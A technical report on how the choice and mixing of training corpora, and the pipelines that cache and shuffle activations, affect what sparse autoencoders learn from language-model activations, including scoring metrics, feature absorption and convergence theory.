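# Training data for sparse autoencoders: mixing corpora, caching activations and generalisation

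## What a sparse autoencoder learns from, and what robust means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of a larger network from a small number of learned features. Researchers mostly train SAEs on language models, because the features often correspond to things a person can name, such as legal vocabulary, the Golden Gate Bridge or the apostrophe in "don't". To train one, they run a large body of text through the language model, collect the resulting internal activity, and fit the SAE to it. Different text produces different activity, so the choice of text can change which features the SAE learns. Varied text seems likely to give more robust features, but this is hard to test, partly because people mean at least three different things by "robust".

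### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In Pythia-70M, a small open model common in this research, the list has 512 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector that came in. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the residual stream as the running total at any layer, which is the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far.

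An activation is the vector for one token at one chosen place in this process. By the middle of the network, attention has mixed in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" has a different activation after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans.

Treating each entry of an activation (each "neuron") as a detector for a particular concept works badly. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the residual stream, concepts also have little reason to line up with the coordinate axes, because nothing in the architecture singles those axes out.

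The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, in which the model would represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. The overlaps would cause interference, which is tolerable only if few concepts are present at once. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis. Mixed neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Methods like SAEs can also find readable directions in networks without superposition, so a readable dictionary is weak evidence for it.

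### How the autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, the task is to find the set. An SAE does this with two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation and x̂ ("x-hat") is its reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b, and the function σ sets most values to zero. The vector f(x) is much longer than x, and each of its entries is called a latent. Each latent has a row of W_enc, which determines when it fires, and a column of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The columns of W_dec form the dictionary, and the number of columns is its width. In Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, widths range from about 16,000 to about a million.

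In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) reserve "latent" for what the SAE learned and "feature" for the concept that the language model supposedly represents. The distinction matters because whether a given latent captures a given feature is usually in dispute.

Training lowers a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values. Without a penalty of this kind, a wide SAE could reconstruct its input well without separating the features in it. However, the SAE could reduce the L1 penalty by making every latent value tiny and every dictionary direction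 long, while keeping just as many latents active. Implementations usually prevent this by holding the directions at length one.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and rely on the L1 penalty to push most of the rest there, which also shrinks the values of latents that ought to fire strongly.
- TopK SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on GPT-4, keep the k largest latents for each token and zero the others, with no penalty needed.
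- BatchTopK, the subject of *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the limit to a whole training batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a threshold for each latent, zero anything below it, and penalise the number of active latents directly.

With BatchTopK, the tokens in a batch share a fixed total number of active latents. When corpora are mixed, the number of latents that a line of code receives during training therefore depends on what else is in the batch.

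Every sparse autoencoder design is trained to minimise the average loss over all the activations that the corpus produced, so the training mix affects how much each kind of error counts. An error that occurs only on Korean text counts in proportion to the share of Korean tokens in the corpus, and does not count if there are none.

An SAE trains on a language model's activations, not on text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which text streams through a language model with frozen weights, a buffer collects the vectors from one layer, and the SAE trains on batches from that buffer. The batches contain neither the words nor any label saying which corpus they came from, so a corpus can influence the SAE only through the activations it produces in the model.

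The variety a reader sees in a corpus can therefore differ from the variety in its activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet using text alone. Their Golden Gate Bridge latent also fired on photographs of the bridge, presumably because the model represents the picture and the words in a similar way. Inputs that look nothing alike can thus produce similar activations. The same document also produces different activations in another model or at another layer, so a data mix that suits one SAE may not suit another.

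### The corpora

Six bodies of text come up again and again:

- The Pile is a collection of roughly 800 gigabytes that combines academic writing, web pages, books, dialogue, code and other sources.
- OpenWebText is an open re-creation of the data behind OpenAI's GPT-2, made of web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted.
- FineWeb is a very large set of English web pages that the company Hugging Face filtered out of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
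- RedPajama, in its first version, copies the recipe of Meta's original LLaMA model: mostly web pages, plus code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange.
- TinyStories consists of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using words a three- or four-year-old would know.
- LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million real conversations between members of the public and 25 chatbots.

Several of these corpora could be called diverse, but for different reasons. The Pile and RedPajama mix different kinds of document, while FineWeb has one kind of document on almost every topic. LMSYS-Chat-1M is distinctive more for its format of alternating user and assistant turns than for its subjects. TinyStories is deliberately narrow.

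Researchers often train an SAE on one corpus and test it on another. For *SAEBench*, the field's standard benchmark suite, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs on The Pile and used OpenWebText to measure the SAEs' effect on the model's predictions. The test text is only a little different from the training text, because The Pile contains a web collection of the same type. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new training penalty, includes training runs on both corpora.

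### How researchers score an SAE

L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs had an L0 below 300, out of as many as 34 million latents. Reconstruction gets easier as more latents fire, so comparing the reconstruction of two SAEs with different L0 mostly measures the difference in L0.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet reached at least 65%. Explained variance equals one minus the ratio of the SAE's mean squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation. That second error depends on the test text, so scores on different corpora are hard to compare. If the activations from one corpus vary less, the same absolute error gives a lower score.

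Loss recovered measures damage to the model's behaviour. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and see how much worse it predicts the next token. They use three values of the model's prediction loss (lower is better):

loss recovered = (loss with SAE − loss with zeros) / (original loss − loss with zeros)

Suppose the model's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 11.0 when zeros replace the activation, and is 3.4 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces it. Loss recovered is then (3.4 − 11.0) / (3.0 − 11.0) = 0.95, or 95%.

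That score makes the reconstruction look better than it is. A rise of 0.4 in loss means the model is, in effect, choosing among about one and a half times as many candidate next tokens as before. The score is still high because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues reported 98.2% for their largest SAE on GPT-4, yet with that SAE in place the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Lieberum and colleagues prefer the plain increase in loss, 0.4 in the example. That number also depends on the text, but it isn't inflated by comparison with a very weak baseline.

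Automated interpretability scores are meant to measure whether a person could understand a latent, which none of the scores above do. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads passages where a latent fires, writes a description of the latent, and uses it to predict how strongly the latent fires on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. SAEBench uses a simpler test. A judge model gets 14 passages, four that activate the latent and ten random ones, and picks out those that fit the description. The score is the judge's accuracy.

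A judge that answered "no" every time would get about 71% on that test, assuming the latent doesn't fire on the random passages. For comparison, a typical score is the 84% that Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured on one of the Gemma Scope SAEs. Gao and colleagues add that automated scores can favour descriptions that are too broad. A latent that fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop" may score well with the description "stop". The choice of corpus for the passages also matters (SAEBench uses The Pile), because a latent for something rare in that corpus will be hard to describe from it.

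Sparse probing is the other common test. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a labelled concept such as a news topic from one or a few latents. If the probe succeeds, the SAE has captured the concept in those latents.

Small differences in these scores may be noise. Chanin ran the benchmarks five times on one SAE, varying only the random seed. Two single-run interpretability scores had to differ by about 0.016, and two single-latent probing scores by 0.035, for the difference to be meaningful. A second experiment compared four variants of one SAE design, with three training runs each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven were basic reconstruction measures. Two further SAEBench scores, which measure the effect of deleting the latents tied to a concept, could fall as training continued. Swapping a tenth of the training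 text is probably a small change, like the differences between those variants, so a slight gain from one run with a new mix is poor evidence that the mix is better.

### Three meanings of robust

The first meaning of robust features is good reconstruction on other text. Researchers test this by training the SAE on one corpus and measuring explained variance or loss on another. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on parts of The Pile. The SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect the SAEs did poorly on Europarl because their training data was mostly English.

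The second meaning is reproducibility, or whether an SAE trained again with another random seed or another sample of text learns the same latents. Researchers check this by pairing the latents of the two SAEs and counting the close matches.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the same latents as an SAE trained on more data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens and compared them with a 500-million-token reference. On Gemma-2-2B, the 5-million-token SAE came fairly close to the reference in loss recovered, but only 2% of its latents had a strict match in the reference, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. Barez and colleagues report that changing only the seed often leaves fewer than half the latents the same, so these percentages could not get close to 100, but 2% is still very low.

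The third meaning is usefulness for a task on unfamiliar text. For example, a detector for toxic language built from a few latents should keep working on messages unlike those used to build it. Ordinary sparse probing doesn't test this. SAEBench trains and tests its probes on separate examples from the same datasets, so a probe for the topic of news articles is tested on other news articles.

An SAE can reconstruct perfectly and still fail here. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that represents a pig as a "mammal" direction plus a "pig" direction. An SAE could learn one latent for each direction, and both would fire on pigs. Or it could learn a single latent for the sum, which fires on pigs, and a mammal latent that fires on every mammal except pigs. The reconstructions are identical, but the sparsity penalty favours the second solution because it uses one latent for a pig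 instead of two. Someone who tested the mammal latent on articles about zoos might find nothing wrong with it, but it would fail to fire on pigs in a farming report.

"Unfamiliar" is also ambiguous, because text can be new to the SAE, to the probe or to the language model itself, and a failure means something different in each case. If the text is new only to the SAE, a better training mix might help, but no mix will produce good features for a kind of text the language model never learned to handle. Anyone who claims that diverse data gives robust features therefore has to specify which test the features passed and whether the text was new to the SAE, the probe or the model. The rest of this report keeps these three cases separate.

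## Theory of how the training mix decides which features are learned

An SAE's training loss on a mix of two corpora is a weighted average of its losses on each. If a share w of the tokens comes from corpus A and the rest from corpus B, then

R(θ) = w R_A(θ) + (1 − w) R_B(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the SAE's weights, and R_A(θ) is the SAE's average loss on activations from A. An SAE has a limited number of latents, so a change that lowers the loss on A often raises it on B, and w determines which changes are worth making. If one SAE could reconstruct activations from both corpora perfectly without becoming less sparse, w would hardly matter.

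### Which concepts get a latent

In a simplified model, each activation is a sum of orthogonal concept directions, and concept i appears on a fraction p_i of tokens with strength s_i. An SAE with no latent for the concept makes a squared error of s_i² each time it appears, which adds p_i s_i² to the mean squared error. (The decoder's bias vector can supply the concept's average amount, which lowers this to p_i(1 − p_i)s_i², but the difference is negligible for rare concepts.) A latent for the concept removes that error but adds a sparsity penalty λ each time it fires. When λ is small, an SAE with N latents gets the lowest loss by covering the N concepts with the largest p_i s_i².

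Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analysed the case where every concept has strength 1. In this case, an SAE with N latents learns the N most frequent concepts, and a wider SAE adds concepts in decreasing order of frequency. Their derivation assumes that each latent is used for a single concept and that concepts don't overlap. They acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

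In a mix, the frequency that counts is the pooled one, p = w p_A + (1 − w) p_B. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A concept of strength 1 appears on 1 in 200 chat tokens and 1 in 1,000,000 web tokens, and the dictionary has room for every concept whose omission would cost at least 0.0001. On web text alone the concept's cost is 0.000001, a hundred times too small. With a share w of chat, it gets a latent once

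w × 0.005 + (1 − w) × 0.000001 ≥ 0.0001

which happens at w ≈ 0.02. So 2% chat is enough, while 1% leaves the concept at about half the cutoff.

The cutoff moves as the mix changes, because it is the loss from omitting the last concept that fits. Adding chat multiplies the frequency of every web-only concept by the same factor, 1 − w, so their ranking relative to one another stays the same. They lose latents only when chat concepts overtake them. If ten thousand chat concepts rise above the cutoff, the ten thousand others that were closest to it drop out. A concept that is equally common in both corpora has the same frequency at every w. The model therefore predicts that a moderate change of mix keeps the common latents and replaces the rare ones.

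Wider dictionaries may not capture the rare concepts, though. Some features seem to have more than one dimension (a position on a circle, say), and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering such a feature with more and narrower latents. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the circle could take up dozens of latents before the loss levelled off. When they simulated a dictionary in which only the most frequent feature behaved like this, 100 million latents covered just 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in real SAEs. When their artificial shapes varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the loss levelled off early and the problem went away.

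Frequency also affects how fast an SAE learns a feature. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) showed that ordinary gradient training learns a dictionary direction more slowly the less often that direction is active. A rare concept may therefore lack a good latent when training stops, even if the lowest-loss dictionary would include one. Their correction rescales each update by the Fisher information, which measures how much a change in the parameters changes the model's probabilities. They proved that rare and common features then have the same local learning rate. With 524,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, their method matched the Gemma Scope SAEs on sparse probing after about 6 million training tokens, against 8 billion for Gemma Scope. The method also replaces the usual encoder with an iterative procedure, so this result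 can't be attributed to the correction alone. Correcting the learning speed also doesn't change which dictionary has the lowest loss, so the concepts that belong in it would still depend on the pooled frequencies.

Another option is to keep the corpus and change how the loss combines tokens. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, replaced the average with a "tilted" loss:

L_t = (1/t) log( average of e^(t × loss on each token) )

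As t approaches zero, the tilted loss becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. For example, if 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 5, the average is 1.04, but the tilted loss with t = 5 is about 4.1. Training then gives nearly all the weight to that one token. Muhamed and colleagues reported that the tilted loss improved detection of rare concepts but made latents less specific. The tilt favours tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly, and these don't always contain rare concepts, since an unusually large activation can also have a large error.

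### Frequency and dictionary size in a real model

The best-known measurement of the frequency effect is from May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues checked how completely their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet covered families of related concepts. They put a concept in a prompt, took the five latents that fired most strongly on its last token, had Sonnet describe each one, and asked a human rater whether any description picked out the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest SAE, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

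Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each word appeared in text resembling the SAE's training data. Elements almost always had a latent if they were mentioned frequently, but not if they were mentioned rarely. Live latents were those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. In each of the three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest SAE had only about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one in 12 million. Extrapolating from this, they suggested that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

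This is roughly what the simplified model predicts. Word frequencies approximately follow Zipf's law, under which the Nth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/N, so the frequency of the rarest concept that fits in the dictionary should be inversely proportional to the dictionary's size. If all concepts have equal strength, the model predicts a sharp cutoff, but the measured curve was a gradual S-shape. Differences in strength between concepts or errors in the word counts (a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal) could explain the gradual curve.

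The result doesn't show whether the SAEs' training data or Sonnet's matters, because the two closely resembled each other and a rare borough was rare in both. The SAE may have had too few examples to learn the borough, or Sonnet may have represented it too weakly for any SAE to find. Separating these explanations requires holding the model fixed and changing only the SAE's corpus, as researchers later did with chat text and the concept of refusal. An SAE can also capture a concept without having a dedicated latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

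Later evidence points the same way, but I would not call any of it a replication of the threshold.

Muhamed and colleagues finetuned one SAE on a general web corpus and another on 13.9 million tokens of physics-related text retrieved from that same corpus. The second SAE's latents covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers, a gain that came from reweighting existing text rather than adding a new source. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, reports that the latent that best matched the concept of birds with purple underparts retrieved four images without the attribute. Very few training images showed such birds. It is plausible that the SAE had too few examples to learn the concept, but this is a single case and the explanation is untested.

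### How varied text separates concepts

The training mix determines which concepts appear together, as well as how often each one appears. In a corpus of contracts, legal vocabulary and a formal tone nearly always coincide, so training gives an SAE little incentive to learn separate features for them. Forum posts asking for legal advice contain legal vocabulary without the formal tone, and physics papers have a formal tone without the legal vocabulary.

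Suppose a and b are at right angles, each with strength 1, and the SAE incurs a penalty λ for every active latent. Three dictionaries are possible, with these losses per token:

| Latents in the dictionary | Both concepts present | Only one present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One merged latent, a+b | λ | ½ + λ |
| Two latents, a and b | 2λ | λ |
| Three latents, a, b and a+b | λ | λ |

The ½ is there because a merged latent can reproduce only half the squared length of a when a appears alone. (For λ below ½, firing it and accepting that error is still cheaper than leaving it off.) If a and b always occur together, the merged latent costs λ and the separate latents cost 2λ, so merging wins. Let q be the fraction of tokens with both concepts and r the fraction with exactly one. Separate latents have the lower loss when

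2λq + λr < λq + (½ + λ)r

which simplifies to r > 2λq. At λ = 0.1, the separate latents win once there are more than 20 solo occurrences for every 100 joint ones. The merged solution also frees a latent for some other concept, so in a crowded dictionary the required number is higher.

In this model, text helps separate two concepts only if it contains one without the other. Adding a hundred new kinds of contract would make the corpus more varied, but it wouldn't help separate legal vocabulary from formal tone if every contract contained both.

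The separation may not last as the dictionary grows. A third latent for a+b lowers the sparsity penalty by λ each time the two concepts occur together, so training favours adding it back when the SAE has spare latents. An ordinary encoder can implement this: the a+b latent fires only when both concepts are present, and the a latent subtracts any b in the input, so it does not fire when b is present. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the latent for legal vocabulary no longer fires on contracts.

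SAEs that are too narrow have a different problem, which is that a latent can mix correlated features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial data containing two features. When the features occurred independently, the latent learned only the first. When the second was more likely in the presence of the first, the latent also learned some of the second, unless the sparsity penalty was strong. When the second was less likely in the presence of the first, the latent learned a negative amount of it, and a stronger penalty didn't help. The mixing happens because a latent adds the same direction every time it fires, and the direction that minimises the squared error includes whatever other features tend to be present. Given enough latents for both features, the SAE recovered them correctly despite the correlation.

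They looked for the same effect in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, training it further, and measuring how far the old dictionary directions shifted along the new ones. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still greater than chance at 65,536. Changing the training mix can therefore alter a latent without removing it, because it changes which other concepts tend to occur with the latent's own.

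Mixing corpora can create correlations between concepts. Suppose two programming concepts each appear on 10% of code tokens, independently of each other, and never in prose. In an even mix of code and prose, each concept appears on 5% of tokens overall, but on 10% of the tokens that contain the other. Training a narrow SAE on this mix therefore favours blending the two, which training on code alone would not.

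This kind of damage doesn't show up in reconstruction scores. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features with realistic frequencies, correlations and hierarchies. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance but made latents slightly less accurate at detecting the features. The best SAE design reached an F1 score of about 0.88, against 0.97 for probes trained with labels (F1 combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects). Features in real models are probably harder to recover, because every feature in these data is a linear direction by construction.

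### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the case where the set of tokens that activate the broad latent is approximately the union of the sets that activate the narrow ones, and those narrower sets overlap little. Sparsity explains why the overlap is small, because tokens in an overlap would activate several latents at once.

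Splitting a latent leaves fewer latents for new concepts. In the simplified model, a split is worthwhile when the reduction in error times the concept's frequency exceeds the current cutoff. Giving a subject a larger share of the mix should therefore split its concepts more finely and add missing ones. Counting medical latents before and after adding medical text doesn't separate these two effects, so some of the new latents may represent finer divisions of concepts the dictionary already covered.

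Splitting does little harm if the pieces are easy to recognise. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Someone looking for the letter can use both. The paper also names a more harmful variant, feature absorption, in which a general latent has exceptions that nobody would guess from looking at it. The mammal latent in the earlier example from Karvonen and colleagues, which fails on pigs, is a case of absorption.

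The main example in "A is for Absorption" is a latent that fires on tokens starting with "s" but fails to fire on the word "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Deleting the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Deleting it no longer had a significant effect once its "starts with S" component had been removed. The model therefore did use the first-letter information, which the SAE had encoded in the "short" latent instead of the general one. This is called absorption, and the paper found it in every language-model SAE it tested, several hundred in all.

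The mathematics resembles the case of a and b, except that one concept (the child) never appears without the other (the parent). Let p₁₁ be the fraction of tokens with both and p₁₀ the fraction with the parent alone. Chanin and colleagues describe a family of SAEs with a parameter δ, where δ = 0 means two clean latents and δ = 1 means full absorption. Every SAE in the family reconstructs perfectly. The sparsity cost is

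p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

so it falls at a rate of p₁₁ as δ rises, and the minimum is always at full absorption. The proof doesn't hold the dictionary directions at length one. Doing so reduces the saving by about 40% but doesn't remove it.

Varied text can't prevent this, because no text contains the word "short" without its initial "s". The training mix can only change the strength of the incentive, through p₁₁, and whether the child feature gets its own latent. Adding specialised text can therefore damage a general latent. If pigs are rare in the corpus, they get no latent of their own, and the mammal latent fires on them instead. Adding a lot of farming text could give pigs their own latent, and the mammal latent would then stop firing on them. This follows from the model and is not an experimental finding.

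Absorption gets worse in wider SAEs and the blending of correlated features gets worse in narrower ones, so changing the width doesn't fix both problems. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested current SAEs on visual data, including designs meant to produce hierarchies, and found that absorption still systematically damaged them.

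### When two SAEs should converge on the same features

If the corpus has so much influence, it is natural to ask when two SAEs trained on different data should end up with the same dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues proved a theorem about a special case in October 2026. One SAE trains on N activations, and the other trains on a random fraction of them, chosen without regard to their values. To compare the two, they put the latents of one SAE in whatever order best matches the other and measure the remaining distance between the directions, separately for encoders and decoders. The theorem says that both distances shrink to zero as N grows, for any fixed fraction, under four assumptions:

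- Common population objective: both SAEs have the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity method and loss weights, and the kinds of activation have the same weights in both.
- Statistical consistency: with enough data, the average loss on each sample approaches the true average loss, uniformly over all possible SAE weights.
- Optimisation consistency: training gets close to the best SAE for its sample as the amount of data grows.
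- Feature identifiability: all the SAEs with the lowest true loss have the same latents, apart from their order, and any SAE with clearly different latents has a clearly higher loss.

The proof starts from consistency and successful optimisation, which bring each SAE's true loss close to the minimum. By identifiability, an SAE whose directions differ noticeably from the best ones must have a noticeably higher loss. Both SAEs are therefore close to the same dictionary, and so to each other.

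Changing the mix breaks the assumption of a common objective. An SAE trained on 20% chat minimises R(θ) with w = 0.2, while one trained on 80% chat minimises it with w = 0.8. More data brings each SAE closer to the best dictionary for its own objective, but the theorem does not imply that the two dictionaries are the same. They may still be the same, because the theorem's assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, in the simplified model, two mixes that put the same N concepts above the cutoff lead to the same dictionary. Selecting activations for variety instead of at random also changes the objective, even if every activation comes from the same corpus.

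Identifiability is the assumption most open to doubt. The absorption family shows how it can fail, because every value of δ gives a perfect reconstruction and only the sparsity penalty selects one. Dictionaries also vary so much with the random seed alone that either identifiability or optimisation must fail at realistic data sizes, or those sizes are too small for a result about the limit to be informative. Even if SAEs did converge, their latents could still be wrong. For example, two SAEs trained on unlimited contracts could agree perfectly on a latent that merges legal vocabulary with formal tone.

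### Features of the model or of the dataset?

An SAE is trained on a model's activations on some text, so its features can't be entirely independent of the dataset. Some researchers still want the features to be a property of the language model and not of the dataset. In the more careful version of their argument, an SAE will miss a concept that is absent from its training text, even though the model has a feature for it. The London boroughs without a latent may be examples. The objection is to latents that exist only because a concept is common in the dataset, whether or not the model uses it, since they would make the SAE a poor guide to the model.

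The merged latent for a+b shows how this could happen. Suppose the model represents legal vocabulary and formal tone separately and uses them for different purposes. An SAE trained on contracts can still learn a single latent for both, because they repeatedly appear together in the text. The sum of the two directions does occur in the activations, but the SAE treats it as one unit because of the corpus, not because the model uses it as one.

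Training the SAE on the same text as the language model would not guarantee that its latents match the concepts the model uses. Concepts that are common in the model's training data are more likely to be ones it uses, but if contracts dominated that data too, SAE training would still favour merging concepts that appear together, however the model represented them. A merged latent could also be correct, because a model trained on millions of examples of two concepts together may well have learned to treat them as a unit.

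More text containing a concept should help the SAE learn a feature it missed, up to the limits of the dictionary. But if a latent reflects the corpus, more of the same text only strengthens the incentive that produced it. Steering the model along the merged direction wouldn't expose the error, because the output would become both more legal and more formal whether the model stores one feature or two. A better test is to run the model on text outside the corpus, such as informal legal advice. If the activations contain the legal direction without the formal one, the model can represent them separately, and the merged latent resulted from training the SAE on contracts.

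## How activations are collected, cached and mixed

In the loss for a mixed corpus, w is the share of the SAE's training activations that come from corpus A. This share may differ from what the researcher intended, because some of the steps that turn documents into training batches can change w, or how heavily an activation counts, without warning.

### From documents to batches

A tokeniser first turns each document into tokens. The researcher then arranges the tokens into contexts, the fixed-length stretches that the model reads in one go. Packing joins documents end to end, usually with a separator token between them, so that every context is full. Alternatively, the researcher can give each document its own context, cutting off any excess and filling any gap with padding tokens. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a guide to a popular open-source library, suggests tokenising the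 corpus in advance because this step can slow training. The guide also states that longer contexts give better SAEs but slower training, though it gives no measurements.

The language model then processes the contexts, and a short piece of code attached to one layer copies out that layer's vectors. According to OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to another library, this step takes up most of the training time, so the guide recommends running the model in 16-bit precision. If the researcher wants chat data with the model's own replies, the model has to generate them one token at a time, which is slow. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes generating all the conversations first, then running the finished text through the model, which can process many of its tokens in parallel.

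Some activation vectors are not worth keeping. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues discarded those at padding tokens and at the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The start token matters because in many language models the first vector in a context is far longer than the rest. If it is 30 times as long as a typical one, its squared length is 900 times as large, so in a context of 1,024 tokens it accounts for nearly half of the total squared length. Padding is easier to overlook. A worked example in the SAELens documentation pads short film reviews to 256 tokens and passes on every vector, so the SAE trains on the padding too.

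Activations also need a common scale, because their raw lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. The squared error grows with the square of the length, while the number of active latents does not, so the same sparsity penalty λ would have very different effects at different layers. Lieberum and colleagues multiplied all the activations from one place in the model by a single number that brings their mean squared length to 1. After training, they built this scaling into the SAE's weights so that the SAE accepts raw activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept this method for SAEs on the newer Gemma 3 models, and a recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also uses one constant for the whole dataset. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) instead scaled each activation to length 1, which removes differences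 in length.

The last step before training is to shuffle the activations. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their activations are highly correlated, and a batch drawn from a single document would bias the SAE towards that document. Shuffling spreads each batch over many documents, with the number depending on the size of the pool being shuffled. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on medical text from a pool of about 30,000 contexts. The pools in tutorial code are much smaller. The table assumes full contexts of 1,024 tokens and a batch of 4,096 activations.

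| Pipeline | Activations in the pool | Contexts in the pool | Average activations per context in a batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenMOSS example | 16,384 | 16 | 256 |
| SAELens example | 100,000 | about 100 | about 42 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | about 1 million | about 1,000 | about 4 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | about 31 million | about 30,000 | about 0.1 |

Users can change the sizes in the two tutorial examples. It isn't clear how large the pool has to be. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that a perfect shuffle would not have improved their SAEs much, but they did not check this systematically.

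### Caches and buffers

A pipeline with an activation cache runs the model over the corpus once and writes the vectors to disk. A pipeline with an activation buffer keeps a pool of vectors in memory, trains on them, throws them away and runs the model again to get more. The buffer in SAELens works in four steps:

1. Collect activations until the buffer is full.
2. Shuffle them.
3. Hand out half of them as training batches and keep the other half.
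4. Refill the buffer with new activations and shuffle again.

O'Neill and colleagues likewise refilled their buffer when it was half empty. Because half the old activations remain, each batch can contain text from before and after the refill.

Caches are large because an activation takes up far more space than the token it came from. In Gemma-2-2B, an activation has 2,304 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, 500 million tokens from one layer need

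500,000,000 × 2,304 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.3 terabytes

The same tokens stored as 4-byte IDs would take 2 gigabytes. Storing activations at 32-bit precision doubles the 2.3 terabytes, and each additional layer needs the same amount of storage.

The early caches were small. For their 2023 paper, Cunningham and colleagues saved 5 to 50 million activations from The Pile and went through them one to three times, which took less than an hour on one GPU. For Pythia-70M, which has 512 numbers per activation, the largest cache would take about 51 gigabytes at 2 bytes per number. A year later, Gemma Scope needed about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of storage. Lieberum and colleagues used 32-bit precision, so the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes, and they collected activations from three places in every layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) involved storing about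 110 petabytes of data, according to Google DeepMind's release announcement.

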